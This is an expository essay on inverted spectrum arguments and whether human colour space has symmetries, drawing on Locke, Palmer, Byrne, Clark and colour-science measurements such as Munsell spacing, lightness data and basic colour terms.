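# Inverted spectrum arguments and the asymmetries of colour space

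## Spectrum inversion and the idea that relations fix qualities

The inverted spectrum is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Two people use colour words alike and sort coloured objects alike, but ripe tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other, and grass looks the way tomatoes do. Philosophers have used the case against several theories of the mind, including one about sensory qualities. A quality (also called a "quale", plural "qualia") is the property that makes seeing red differ in character from seeing green. Some philosophers and scientists hold that the similarities and differences among qualities settle which quality each one is. That would be hard to maintain if the qualities could trade places while every similarity and difference stayed the same. Whether they could depends on whether the arrangement of colours has a symmetry, which is partly a mathematical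 question and partly a question about human eyes and brains.

### Locke's violet and marigold

John Locke (1689), in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, gave the earliest explicit version of the inverted spectrum. Suppose that, because people's organs differ, a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. ("Idea" is Locke's word for what is before the mind in perception.) The first man still gets one constant appearance from things with the texture of a violet and another from things with the texture of a marigold. He calls violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", as everybody does, and can tell them apart and talk about them as well as anyone. Locke thought nobody could ever find out, because "one man's mind could not pass into another man's body" to see what appearances arise there.

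Locke drew a more modest conclusion from this than later writers did. In a chapter on whether ideas can be true or false, he argued that neither man has a false idea, because people use simple ideas such as that of blue as marks to distinguish things, and a mark serves that purpose as long as it stays constant. He also thought that an object usually produces very nearly the same idea in different minds, though he declined to give his reasons for thinking so. He was not pressing a sceptical worry, and he added that the contrary supposition would be of little use even if someone could prove it.

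The philosopher Alex Byrne, who surveys the later literature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inverted Qualia*, picks out three features of the case. The inversion dates from birth, the two men speak the same language, and their behaviour doesn't reveal the difference. Byrne also notes that Locke left much out, including how the green leaves of the two flowers look to the inverted man. From here on, an inversion means a systematic reassignment of qualities to stimuli, so anyone who proposes one must say how it reassigns every colour, including greens, browns and pinks.

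Locke had a near precursor in Nicolas Malebranche, whom Byrne quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*. Malebranche wrote in the 1670s of people who see an object as yellow with one eye and as green or blue with the other. If such people had seen only blue where others see green, and had always heard others call it "green", they would have supposed that they saw what everyone sees. The name "inverted spectrum" came much later and fits poorly. Philosophers use it for a rearrangement of the whole range of colours. In the usual case the spectrum itself is not turned over, lemons stay yellow, and many of the hues involved, including a large range of purples, do not occur in the spectrum.

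### Hue, saturation and lightness

On the usual account, that range has three dimensions. Hue distinguishes red from green or from bluish red. Saturation is the vividness of the hue. Pastels have little of it, and black, white and the greys have none. Lightness runs from black to white. These dimensions can be represented in space, with lightness on a vertical axis with white at the top, hue as the angle around the axis, and saturation as the distance from it. Every surface colour then has a location, and together the locations fill a body called the colour solid.

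A colour solid is one kind of colour space, which arranges colours as points so that more similar colours lie closer together. Different colour spaces serve different purposes. The hue circle of the Natural Color System spaces yellow, red, blue and green equally, while the Munsell system, long used in American art and industry, adds purple as a fifth equally spaced hue. Byrne warns against assuming that exactly one colour space is the real one. A colour space may also need more than three dimensions. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, points out that three are enough for controlled patches in a laboratory, but that gloss, translucency and shadow add further ways for things to look different.

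Locke's swap can naturally be read as a half-turn of the colour solid about its vertical axis. This swaps yellows with blues and reds with greens, and leaves the greys unchanged.

### Why relations attract

Structural individuation is the thesis that a quality's position in a quality space makes it the quality it is and distinguishes it from every other. A quality space arranges the qualities of one sense by their relations to one another. On the rival view, each quality has its character independently of the others, so someone who had only ever seen one colour would still know which colour it was. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) deny this in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. They hold that without other experiences to compare it with, such a person could not know which colour it was, or that it was a colour.

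Much of the appeal comes from how hard most people find it to describe a quality such as the look of red. Ned Block once answered the question of what such qualities are with Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz, that anyone who has to ask will never know. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, thinks the difficulty comes from taking qualities one at a time. Comparisons are easy to give and often informative, as when someone says that a shade is closer to the yellow of a lemon than to the yellow of a canary. They even help with a quality that the listener has never experienced.

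Clark has a further reason, based on the variation among people with normal colour vision. In an experiment Byrne describes, 50 people picked the light that looked green to them with no trace of blue or yellow. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres to either side of a person's own choice looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. So no particular light can define that green. But each person has some light that looks like an unmixed green, and orange lies between red and yellow for everyone. Clark concludes that a definition of orange that holds across people can mention only orange's place among the other colours.

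Clark also argues from necessity. If orange were self-contained, its resemblance to red and yellow would be accidental, and the same quality might have resembled blue instead, which Clark finds inconceivable. This argument seems weaker than the one from variation, because a believer in self-contained qualities can answer that the resemblance follows from what orange and red are in themselves, much as the ratio of two sticks' lengths follows from the length of each.

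To build a quality space, an experimenter starts from one stimulus and works outward by just noticeable differences, the smallest differences a perceiver can reliably detect, until further change yields nothing perceptible. The fewer steps between two stimuli, the closer together the experimenter places the corresponding qualities. Rosenthal grants that nobody would map a whole sense this way, since it would take too long. In practice, researchers collect judgements of the form "this is more like that than like the other" and use multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, to find the arrangement that fits them best.

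The defenders disagree about which relations fix a quality. Clark relies on similarity among the qualities themselves. Rosenthal distrusts introspective judgements of similarity and trusts only discriminations between stimuli, so on his view a quality's barely distinguishable neighbours fix it. Fink and colleagues hold that the whole structure fixes each quality, which implies that people with red–green colour blindness see every colour differently from other people, including blue and yellow. Their paper is mainly about how neuroscientists should look for the brain states behind experience, but they say they are sympathetic to the stronger claim that only relations make a quality what it is.

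Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, cites David Chalmers and Joseph Levine for the objection that a complete account of the relations between colour feelings might still leave out the individual feelings themselves. Clark accepts that his account omits any inner nature of these feelings, on the ground that there is none to explain. Stated this way, the dispute is a deadlock between intuitions. Inversion matters because it offers a way to test the relational view by its own standards.

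### Structures and their symmetries

Fink and colleagues define a structure as a set of items together with relations among them. An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two structures that preserves all relations, so items in the first stand in a relation exactly when their counterparts in the second stand in the corresponding one. An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism of a structure onto itself. Every structure has the trivial automorphism, which maps each item to itself, so the interesting question is whether it has any others.

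In a square with sides of length 1 and corners A, B, C and D in order, neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners are √2 apart. If these distances are the only relations, any other square with sides of length 1 is isomorphic to this one. The four corners can be mapped one-to-one onto themselves in 24 ways, and eight of these preserve every distance: the trivial mapping, three rotations and four reflections. A quarter-turn, which sends A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, is an automorphism. Exchanging A and B while leaving C and D alone is not, because A and C are √2 apart but their images, B and C, are only 1 apart.

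Distances alone don't distinguish the corners of the square, because each corner has two neighbours at distance 1 and one opposite corner at distance √2. If we move A outward along the diagonal, away from C, only two of the eight automorphisms remain, the trivial one and the reflection that exchanges B and D. If we then move the points slightly so that all six distances differ, only the trivial automorphism remains, and distances alone are enough to describe each point uniquely.

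### The argument from symmetry

Colours can take the place of corners. Byrne calls the ordinary perceiver Nonvert and the inverted one Invert. If a stimulus x produces the quality q(x) in Nonvert, it produces f(q(x)) in Invert, where f is the inversion. If f is an automorphism of colour space, the distance between f(q(x)) and f(q(y)) equals the distance between q(x) and q(y) for every pair of stimuli x and y. Nonvert and Invert will then agree about which things look alike, and by how much. The argument against structural individuation starts from this agreement.

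1. Relations fix qualities: two different qualities always differ in their pattern of relations to the rest.
2. An inversion that is an automorphism of colour space preserves all the relations in that space.
3. Colour space has a non-trivial automorphism, say one that carries red to green.
4. Red and green therefore have the same pattern of relations, although they are different qualities.
5. So relations leave something open, namely which of the two is which, and premise 1 is false.

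Clark regards some inversions as harmless. Suppose that the stimuli which used to produce orange now produce some other quality, and different stimuli produce orange. Clark argues that orange is still the same quality, because it still lies between red and yellow; only its causes have changed. An inversion would refute Clark only if orange stayed orange while moving to a different place among the colours, and Clark cannot conceive of that. This defence works only if different places have different descriptions. If an automorphism carries red to green, their places have the same description, so saying that a quality keeps its place no longer settles whether it is red or green.

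The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, and the usual reply is to deny it. If colour space has only the trivial automorphism, every reshuffling of the same qualities changes at least one relation among them. Clark thinks it overwhelmingly likely that colour space, a "lumpy" product of biology, is like this. Byrne uses one such irregularity against Locke. Yellows reach their greatest saturation at a higher lightness than blues do. If the inversion is a half-turn of the colour solid, Invert will judge the most vivid things he calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid things he calls "yellow", the reverse of what other people judge. So if Invert's vision is otherwise normal, Locke was wrong to think that the swap could never be detected. This objection applies only to the half-turn; the psychologist Stephen Palmer has proposed three other mappings that avoid the mismatch.

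In Rosenthal's version of the reply, any inversion distorts the relations if the space has no axis of symmetry. If it has one, the two sides have identical relations, so the space represents the qualities on one side as identical with those on the other and in effect folds over on itself. Neither claim is quite right. A parallelogram with unequal sides and no right angles has no axis of symmetry, but a half-turn still carries it onto itself, so the defender needs to exclude every non-trivial automorphism, rotations as well as reflections. The second claim is more doubtful. Folding the square along the diagonal through A and C puts B on D, although B and D are √2 apart. By Rosenthal's own rule, discriminating two stimuli takes two different qualities, so a perceiver who can tell red things from green things has two qualities, even if a symmetry of the space swaps them. The reply therefore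 depends on the asymmetry of the space.

Asymmetry is also limited in that it blocks only the exchange of qualities within one space, which would be an automorphism. It leaves open whether all the qualities could be replaced by different ones that stand in the same relations, which would be an isomorphism between two spaces.

### One person or two, and what counts as undetectable

Locke's case compares two people, but other versions concern a single person whose colour experiences change, as in an example of Wittgenstein's that Sydney Shoemaker later developed. Someone whose experiences changed overnight could remember how things used to look and report the change, whereas nobody has both Nonvert's experiences and Invert's. Some philosophers hold that comparing qualities across people makes no sense, in which case Locke's story does not describe a possibility. The numbered argument works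 with either version, because its premises concern relations among qualities and not who has them.

"Undetectable" also needs care because, as Ross observes, an inversion is undetectable only relative to some range of properties. An inversion is behaviourally undetectable if it makes no difference to anything that people do or are disposed to do, including how they name colours, sort samples and judge similarity. Detectability here is a matter of principle, so an inversion that shifted one borderline judgement would count as detectable even if nobody ever noticed. Functional undetectability is a stronger condition, which requires the two people's experiences to have the same causal relations to stimuli, to their other mental states and to behaviour. Any difference in behaviour implies a functional difference, but two people could behave alike while their inner states were differently organised.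 Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, can therefore accept a behaviourally undetectable inversion, and only a functionally undetectable one would refute their view. Block allows that even a functionally undetectable inversion might show up in a brain scan. From here on, "undetectable" on its own means behaviourally undetectable.

An automorphism does not guarantee undetectability of either kind, because it preserves only the relations included in the structure. If one corner of the square is marked as special and the mapping must preserve the mark, the eight automorphisms drop to two. Similarly, a colour space that contains only distances might be symmetrical, but lose that symmetry once the structure also includes which colours look warm and which look cool. Invert would then call glowing coals cold-looking, and the inversion would be detected. But anyone who uses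 warmth to defend structural individuation must hold that warmth is part of what makes red the quality it is, and not merely something people feel in response to red. Clark's and Rosenthal's definitions, which mention only similarity and discrimination, do not obviously allow for that.

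## Which inversions the colour circle and colour solid allow

How many inversions might go undetected depends on which relations belong to the colour space. In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, a chapter based on an analysis he published in 1999, Palmer starts with similarity alone, adds other relations one at a time, and checks after each addition which mappings of the colours onto themselves still preserve all the relations included so far. He first assumes that the two people being compared have the same set of colour experiences and differ only in which stimuli produce which. He later drops this assumption and considers people whose experiences are nothing like ours.

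### Similarity on a circle

Palmer begins with Newton's colour circle, which has the saturated hues around its rim. Such an arrangement is based on judgements about three colours at a time, for example that red is more like orange than like green. We can place red at 0°, orange at 45°, yellow at 90°, chartreuse (a yellow-green) at 135°, green at 180°, cyan (a blue-green) at 225°, blue at 270° and purple at 315°. If the circle is perfect, the similarity of two hues depends only on the angle between them.

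An automorphism of this circle must preserve all these angles. Suppose it sends red to the hue at angle c. Orange lies 45° from red, so it must go to one of the two hues that lie 45° from c, and the positions of red and orange then determine the position of every other hue. If orange goes to c + 45°, the mapping is a rotation, which sends each angle θ to θ + c. If orange goes to c − 45°, the mapping is a reflection about a diameter, which sends θ to c − θ. Since c can be any angle, infinitely many rotations and infinitely many reflections preserve similarity.

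One of the reflections literally inverts the spectrum, reversing the order of its colours. Palmer takes the visible spectrum to run from 400 to 700 nanometres and reflects the circle about the diameter through the midpoint, 550. With the angles above, this is roughly the reflection with c = 315°. It swaps red with purple, orange with blue, yellow with cyan, and chartreuse with green. Because it reflects the whole circle, it also gives a counterpart to each of the purples that the spectrum lacks.

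Similarity judgements would not expose this inversion. Nonvert, the ordinary perceiver, looks at a red, an orange and a green sample and says that the red one is more like the orange one than the green one. The same samples look purple, blue and chartreuse to Invert. Purple is 45° from blue and 180° from chartreuse, the same angles that separate red from orange and from green, so Invert gives the same answer. The same goes for any other three samples. If colours were related only by their similarity around the circle, Locke would have been right that nobody could detect the inversion.

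### Hues that look unmixed

Palmer next adds what he calls colour composition. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, and purple looks like a mixture of red and blue, but one shade of red shows no trace of any other colour. Vision scientists call a hue with such a shade a unique hue. On the standard account, which some researchers dispute, there are four: red, yellow, green and blue. Composition is a separate relation from similarity. Red lies between orange and purple on the circle, but, as Palmer points out, nobody says that it looks like a mixture of the two.

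This is enough to detect someone whose rainbow is reversed. When asked to pick out the samples that look unmixed, Invert picks the purple one, because it gives him the experience Nonvert has of pure red. For the same reason he picks the samples that everyone calls orange, cyan and chartreuse, and he says that the red, yellow, green and blue ones look mixed. He has learned to call the purple sample "purple", but that doesn't help him, because he was asked how it looks.

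An inversion that preserves composition has to send unique hues to unique hues. It need not send red to red, since the requirement is only that whatever takes the place of an unmixed hue is itself unmixed. The four unique hues sit at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so c now has to be a multiple of 90°. A rotation by 45° fails, for instance, because it sends red to orange. Eight mappings are left:

- The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The first is the trivial automorphism, or identity, which Palmer lists as a rotation by 360°. The rotation by 90° sends red to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue and blue to red.
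- The reflection that exchanges red with green and leaves yellow and blue alone, and the one that exchanges yellow with blue and leaves red and green alone.
- The reflection that exchanges red with yellow and green with blue, and the one that exchanges red with blue and yellow with green.

These are the eight symmetries of a square whose corners are the unique hues. Seven of them would change how things look. Locke's half-turn is one of these seven, so it also passes this test.

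### Adding lightness

The circle leaves out saturation and lightness, which Palmer adds in his third step. He draws the colour solid as a lopsided spindle whose rim tilts upwards at yellow, because vivid yellows are lighter than vivid blues.

Coordinates make it possible to check every mapping. Let r run from green (−1) to red (+1), y from blue (−1) to yellow (+1), and l from black (−1) to white (+1), with middle grey at (0, 0, 0). In a simplified version of the spindle, the most saturated red is (1, 0, 0), green (−1, 0, 0), yellow (0, 1, 0.5) and blue (0, −1, −0.5). The 0.5 is only illustrative, and any other tilt between 0 and 1 would give the same count.

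Each of the eight hue mappings can keep or reverse lightness, which makes sixteen candidates. Eight of these fail because they send yellow to red or green. In this model, the most saturated yellow is much lighter than middle grey, while the most saturated red and green are as light as middle grey. Another four fail because they reverse only one of the blue–yellow and black–white axes. They would require a vivid dark yellow or a vivid light blue, and the solid has neither. That leaves the identity and three inversions. The last column of the table shows where each of these four mappings sends a dark orange like that of a brown leather shoe, at (0.3, 0.3, −0.4).

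| Mapping | (r, y, l) goes to | Dark orange goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (r, y, l) | dark orange (0.3, 0.3, −0.4) |
| Red–green reversal | (−r, y, l) | dark yellow-green (−0.3, 0.3, −0.4) |
| Blue–yellow and black–white reversal | (r, −y, −l) | light purple (0.3, −0.3, 0.4) |
| Reversal of all three axes | (−r, −y, −l) | light blue-green (−0.3, −0.3, 0.4) |

Someone with both the blue–yellow and black–white reversals sees a brown (dark orange) shoe the way other people see lilac, a light purple. He calls the shoe "brown" and "dark", as he learned to do. Coal looks white to him and snow looks black. He still agrees with everyone else that the shoe is closer in colour to coal than to snow, because dark orange is 0.73 from black and 1.46 from white, and light purple is 0.73 from white and 1.46 from black.

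The same four mappings result if we ignore composition and use only distances in the solid. White and black are the two tips of the spindle, and yellow and blue are the two points on its rim that are farthest apart. A mapping that preserves all distances therefore either leaves white and black in place or swaps them, and likewise for yellow and blue. White is closer to yellow (1.12) than to blue (1.80), so swapping yellow and blue requires swapping white and black too. The only other choice is whether to swap red and green. The existence of unique hues is disputed, but someone who doubts that any hue really looks unmixed can still accept Palmer's list of three.

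### How the inversions combine

The four mappings form a mathematical group. Performing one and then another always gives one of the four, and each mapping undoes itself, because reversing an axis twice restores it. For example, red–green reversal takes (r, y, l) to (−r, y, l), and reversing blue–yellow and black–white then gives (−r, −y, −l), which is the reversal of all three axes. Combining any two of the three inversions gives the third.

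If two of the inversions preserve a relation, the third does too, because it is their combination. So any single measured relation that rules out one of the three must also rule out at least one of the others.

Palmer regards red–green reversal as the simplest of the three and by far the most plausible. He reports an argument by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin that some people may have it. The eye has three types of cone, most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths, and the visual system codes red and green by the difference between the responses of the medium and long types. One genetic variant puts the medium-wavelength pigment into the long-wavelength cones, and another puts the long-wavelength pigment into the medium-wavelength cones. Either variant alone makes a person red–green colour blind. A person with both would have the two pigments swapped and could tell red from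 green as well as anybody.

Nobody has ever identified such a person. Palmer concludes that if these people exist, red–green reversal is either undetectable or very hard to detect from behaviour. The argument also seems to need the assumption that exchanging the pigments exchanges the experiences. If a developing brain organises its colour pathways according to the signals that reach it, tomatoes might still look red to these people, and we could learn nothing about inversion from their ordinary behaviour.

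### Why Locke's half-turn fails

The 180° rotation that leaves lightness unchanged sends (r, y, l) to (−r, −y, l). It sends the most saturated yellow, (0, 1, 0.5), to (0, −1, 0.5), which would be a blue as vivid as any blue and as light as the most vivid yellow. Human colour space contains no such colour, so the rotation does not map the solid onto itself, and Invert would need a quality that Nonvert lacks.

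A defender of Locke could loosen the inversion and map the most vivid yellow to the most vivid blue that exists, at (0, −1, −0.5). Invert then has only ordinary qualities, but his judgements of similarity change. Suppose he is shown a vivid yellow card, a vivid blue card and a sheet of white paper. The paper looks white to him because the half-turn leaves the greys unchanged, but the yellow card looks blue and the blue card looks yellow. When asked which card is more like the paper, Nonvert points to the yellow one and Invert points to the blue one. The question contains no words for hue or lightness, so Invert can't have learned from other people how to answer it correctly in every case. He might memorise the answer for a particular pair of cards, but then his behaviour would no longer follow from how the cards look.

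The comparison is correct again if the white paper looks black to Invert, because the most vivid blue is as close to black as the most vivid yellow is to white. Blue and yellow can therefore change places only if black and white do too. Another shade of blue or yellow would not help.

According to Ross, philosophers who speak of spectrum inversion typically mean flipping the red–green poles of colour space, the yellow–blue poles, or both. All three inversions pass the tests on the colour circle, but once lightness is included, only the red–green flip works without also reversing black and white.

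### What the count takes for granted

Palmer calls his three inversions approximate symmetries, meaning that they preserve the relations only up to some error. He says the list holds if human colour space has roughly the shape he draws. The count of three is exact only for the simplified solid. Even for that solid, he allows that a fourth kind of evidence, the way languages divide colours into basic categories such as pink and brown, might break all three symmetries.

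The most important simplification is the equal spacing of the unique hues. Without it, the four gaps between them (red to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue, and blue to red) may differ in size. Each inversion exchanges some of these gaps, so it preserves distances only if those gaps are equal.

- Red–green reversal requires red–yellow to equal yellow–green, and green–blue to equal blue–red.
- Blue–yellow and black–white reversal requires red–yellow to equal blue–red, and yellow–green to equal green–blue.
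- Reversal of all three axes requires red–yellow to equal green–blue, and yellow–green to equal blue–red.

Any two of these conditions together make all four gaps equal, so if the gaps are unequal in any way, at most one of the three inversions can remain. Byrne argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that red–green reversal would be detectable because people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. By itself, that inequality rules out the reversal of all three axes, which is the only inversion that exchanges those two gaps. At least one of the other two inversions must also fail, but finding out whether red–green reversal does would require comparing blue–red with green–blue, or red–yellow with yellow–green.

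Other simplifications matter more for some inversions than for others. Red–green reversal requires the most saturated red and green to be equally light, but they can have any lightness, and yellow and blue need not be placed symmetrically. The two inversions that exchange black and white require yellow to be as far above middle grey as blue is below it, and the light half of the solid to match the dark half. Reversing blue–yellow and black–white also requires the most saturated red and green to be exactly as light as middle grey, because it keeps their hues but inverts their lightness. So if human colour space is only slightly irregular, red–green reversal has the best chance of coming close to a symmetry, which fits Palmer's ranking.

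Equal spacing of the unique hues is hard to justify by pointing to an existing colour system. The Natural Color System spaces the four unique hues equally and places the hues between them by how much of each unique hue they appear to contain. An orange that looks half red and half yellow, for example, goes midway between red and yellow. But these proportions only locate a hue within its quarter of the circle. They give no reason to think that the step from red to yellow is as large as the step from blue to red.

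The Munsell system adds a fifth hue, purple, and spaces the five hues equally, so neighbouring ones are 72° apart. Purple lies between blue and red, so if the unique hues sit at the other four positions, the gap from blue to red is 144° and the other three gaps are 72° each. All three of Palmer's inversions then fail on the circle, even before lightness is considered. The only non-trivial mapping that still sends unique hues to unique hues and preserves the angles is the reflection that exchanges red with blue and yellow with green. This reflection fails in the solid because the most saturated yellow is much lighter than the most saturated green, and reversing lightness as well would send that yellow to a green darker than the most saturated one. With Munsell's spacing and Palmer's tilted rim, only the trivial automorphism is left.

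## Measured asymmetries in human colour space

Three inversions preserve every relation among the colours in the simplified colour solid: reversing red and green, reversing blue and yellow together with black and white, and reversing all three axes. Human colour space is less regular, and an inversion fails if it changes even one of these relations.

Philosophers used such irregularities against the inverted spectrum well before Palmer did. Bernard Harrison argued in the 1960s and 1970s that people's colour words divide up the colours unevenly, so an inverted person would be detectable. Clark applied the argument to the colour solid in 1985. C. L. Hardin's *Color for Philosophers* (1988) and *Reinverting the spectrum* (1997) brought in much more vision science. Harrison later defended a stronger claim than the argument from asymmetry needs. His reply to Palmer, *Logical possibility and the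 isomorphism constraint* (1999), argues that nobody can coherently describe two different sets of experiences that stand in all the same relations.

### Saturation and lightness

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz showed that the colours of single-wavelength lights lie at different distances from white, whereas Newton's circle places them all at the same distance. *Quantifying the subjective* (Isaac 2013) describes the experiment. Helmholtz split sunlight with a prism and let two narrow bands through a board with two adjustable slits. Moving a slit changed the wavelength, and widening it let through more light. He then mixed the two lights on a white surface and looked for pairs that made white.

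Helmholtz needed less violet than yellow-green to make white from the two, so he placed violet farther from white. He ranked violet farthest, followed by indigo-blue, then red and cyan-blue, then orange and green, with yellow nearest. Isaac adds that the ranking holds in modern colour spaces. Helmholtz used the amount of light to estimate perceived distance, which works only if perceived brightness rises in proportion to the light, so the order is more reliable than the distances.

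Red–green reversal leaves white where it is, so it requires red and green to be equally far from white. They are not, so the reversal fails. Yellow's low rank does not by itself rule out the other two inversions. They exchange white with black, so they require yellow to be as far from white as blue is from *black*, and Helmholtz didn't measure that. But any measurement that rules out one of the three inversions also rules out at least one other, so at most one is compatible with his result.

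Lightness provides a second test. MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, points out that the purest examples of red, yellow, green and blue differ in lightness. He argues that exchanging red with green, or yellow with blue, would therefore be detectable from the chips people choose on the Munsell array, a chart with 40 columns of hue and rows of lightness. The World Color Survey showed such a chart to speakers of 110 unwritten languages. On Munsell's lightness scale, which runs from 0 for black to 10 for white, the chip most often chosen as the best example of red was at 4, those for green and blue were at 5, and that for yellow was at 8.

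Red–green reversal preserves lightness, so it misses by one step, the difference between 4 and 5. Reversing black and white turns a lightness of 8 into 2, so yellow's counterpart would have to be a blue at 2, three steps darker than the blue that people choose. This test therefore counts against all three inversions, but much more heavily against the two that exchange black and white.

An experimenter can ask which chip in a column looks most vivid. Because the question uses no colour words, it avoids the objection that people learn from one another which red is the best red.

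### Counting hues between red, yellow, green and blue

Byrne's argument relies on unequal counts of distinguishable hues, and Munsell's hue circle provides numbers for it. The circle has 100 steps, with 40 between its principal blue and red and only 20 between its principal green and blue. Red–green reversal leaves blue in place and swaps these two ranges. The 40 steps between blue and red must then fit into 20, so some bluish reds that look different to Nonvert would look the same to Invert.

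This example assumes that Munsell's principal hues are the pure ones. On MacLaury's array, the purest examples of red, yellow, green and blue lie in columns 1, 9, 17 and 29. Each column is 2.5 steps wide, so the arcs between these hues differ from those in the example.

| Arc | Steps between Munsell's principal hues | Steps between purest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red to yellow | 20 | 20 |
| Yellow to green | 20 | 20 |
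| Green to blue | 20 | 30 |
| Blue to red | 40 | 30 |

When the arcs are measured between the purest examples of each colour, red–green reversal passes, because it exchanges two arcs of 20 steps with each other and two arcs of 30 with each other. The mismatch of 40 and 20 disappears mainly because the blue that people pick as purest is several steps closer to purple than Munsell's principal blue. The other two inversions fail because each exchanges arcs of 20 steps with arcs of 30.

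Munsell's steps are meant to look equally large, which is a different standard from being just noticeable. Paul Kay's counts of just noticeable differences conflict with Byrne's claim that there are more distinguishable hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Step counts seem too weak a basis for rejecting red–green reversal, at least until someone settles which counts are right and where the arcs between hues begin and end.

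Some measured irregularities don't bear on inversion. In *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues use a colour diagram whose axes represent differences between cone signals. As one moves around the diagram at a constant rate, hue changes faster in the yellowish directions than in the bluish, magenta or greenish ones. They regard the cause as uncertain. But this irregularity is in how stimuli produce hues, and the hues themselves could still form a perfect circle. An inversion that preserves every distance among the qualities would leave the irregularity unchanged.

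### What a step measures

In 1941 the colour scientist W. D. Wright published what Isaac calls the most serious attempt to measure small colour differences across the whole of colour space. Wright and three postgraduate students looked at a field divided in two, with the same mixture of two lights on each side. The observer changed one of the lights until he noticed a difference, then went back and changed it in the other direction. Wright gave up on just noticeable differences because finding them was too great a strain. He used slightly larger differences that looked equal in size to him, and found that his steps in the first weeks were smaller than his later ones.

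In 1942, David MacAdam had observers match the same colour about 50 times and used the spread of their settings to measure how finely they could discriminate colours. Although his method differed from Wright's, his results showed much the same pattern.

Neither method shows that two just noticeable differences in different parts of colour space are equally large as experiences. Isaac argues that their equality is a stipulation, which no experiment can test. This matters for inversion because Palmer raises the possibility that one person's colour space might be a shrunken version of another's, so that everything looks less vivid to him. If he made up for this by being more sensitive to small differences, counting just noticeable differences would not reveal that his colour space was smaller.

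If Invert's experiences of bluish reds occupy a shorter arc than Nonvert's, he could likewise tell apart just as many samples by being more sensitive to differences along that arc. Rosenthal can reject this because he holds that discriminations between stimuli fix the distances between qualities, so an arc with as many distinguishable steps is no shorter. Someone who thinks similarity is a further fact about the experiences also needs evidence from larger differences, such as judgements that one sample is more like a second than like a third.

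Roxana Bujack and colleagues reported in 2022 that a large colour difference looks smaller than the sum of the small differences along the way. They concluded that colour space is not Riemannian, meaning that one cannot calculate its large distances by adding up small ones along the shortest path. In 2025 the same group set out to define hue, saturation and lightness from the geometry of colour differences alone, which should be relevant to the view that relations fix qualities.

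This result does not break any of the three inversions by itself. If large differences shrink by an amount that depends only on their size, a mapping that preserved all distances before the shrinkage still preserves them after it. Curvature alone doesn't break the inversions either. Isaac describes work from the 1930s and 1940s suggesting that colour space is curved and that no flat map can show all its distances correctly. But a sphere is also curved, and it has infinitely many symmetries. An inversion would break if the curvature, or the rate of shrinkage, differed between a region and its counterpart.

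### Brown, pink and the basic colour terms

Other asymmetries concern the way people sort colours into kinds. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the basic colour terms of many languages, meaning single, frequent words that refer mainly to colours. "Turquoise" doesn't qualify because it is also the name of a stone, and "chartreuse" is too rare. English has eleven basic terms: red, green, blue, yellow, black, white, grey, orange, purple, brown and pink. Kay and Chad McDaniel later treated the first six as primary and derived others from overlaps between them. For example, orange is the overlap of red and yellow, and brown is the overlap of black and yellow. Russian has a further term, *goluboi*, for the overlap of white and blue.

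Palmer uses these categories to show how someone with red–green reversal might be detected. Orange samples look yellow-green to this person, and purple ones look blue-green. The person should find it odd that their language has basic words for those two mixtures but none for the ones that look orange and purple to them. The same check works for the other inversions.

| Category | Red–green reversal | Blue–yellow and black–white reversal | Reversal of all three axes |
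|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (red and yellow) | yellow-green: no term | purple | blue-green: no term |
| Purple (red and blue) | blue-green: no term | orange | yellow-green: no term |
| Brown (black and yellow) | brown | light blue: a term in Russian | light blue: a term in Russian |
| Pink (white and red) | light green: no term | dark red: no term | dark green: no term |

Pink is the only one of the four that counts against all three inversions. Brown is weaker evidence than one might expect. Byrne observes that dark yellow, which is brown, looks like a different colour from yellow, whereas dark blue still looks blue. But the two inversions that exchange yellow with blue also exchange black with white, so they send dark yellow to *light* blue. Brown therefore counts against them only if light blue looks less different from blue than brown does from yellow. English speakers may think it does,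 but Russian has a separate word for light blue.

It is hard to tell how much of this asymmetry comes from colour experience and how much from language. In *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories*, Kadyrgali, Toganas and colleagues (2026) used a large set of human categorisation data to measure how far each hue category extends and how uncertain its boundaries are. They conclude that the categories are unevenly distributed in perceptual space. But people who sort colours into named categories have learned the names, so unequal categories would not prove that the underlying qualities are unevenly arranged.

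Oxford University Press's essay *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* asks whether careful study of people's responses to pink could expose an inverted person, and cites Delwin Lindsey and colleagues (2010) on pink's special properties. They found that people searching a display spot pale reddish targets faster than other pale targets. The advantage did not follow the boundaries of the word "pink", so it is probably not a product of language. They attributed it to early visual signals that combine differently from the ones that produce perceived colour. This weakens the argument from asymmetry, because an inverted person whose early signals were normal would have the same advantage, whatever pink looked like to him.

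Palmer is "not totally convinced" that asymmetries between categories would be easy to detect in behaviour. The asymmetries are subtle, and someone who had used the words "orange" and "purple" all his life might no longer find them strange, even if the colours he saw would naturally divide up another way. Palmer suggests that this may be why nobody has found a person with red–green reversal.

If Palmer's doubt is right, it supports Locke's claim more than it weakens structural individuation. Suppose pink differs from red in a way that light green doesn't differ from green, but training prevents any test from detecting this. Red–green reversal would then be undetectable, as Locke thought, but it would still change a relation among the qualities. It would therefore not be an automorphism and could not support the argument from symmetry.

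### Warm, cool, light and dark

Languages with fewer colour words often use one word for two or more primary colours. Palmer lists a "warm" category that covers red and yellow, a "cool" one that covers green and blue, and two larger ones that add white to the warm colours or black to the cool ones. Few languages, if any, have one word for both green and yellow, or for both red and blue.

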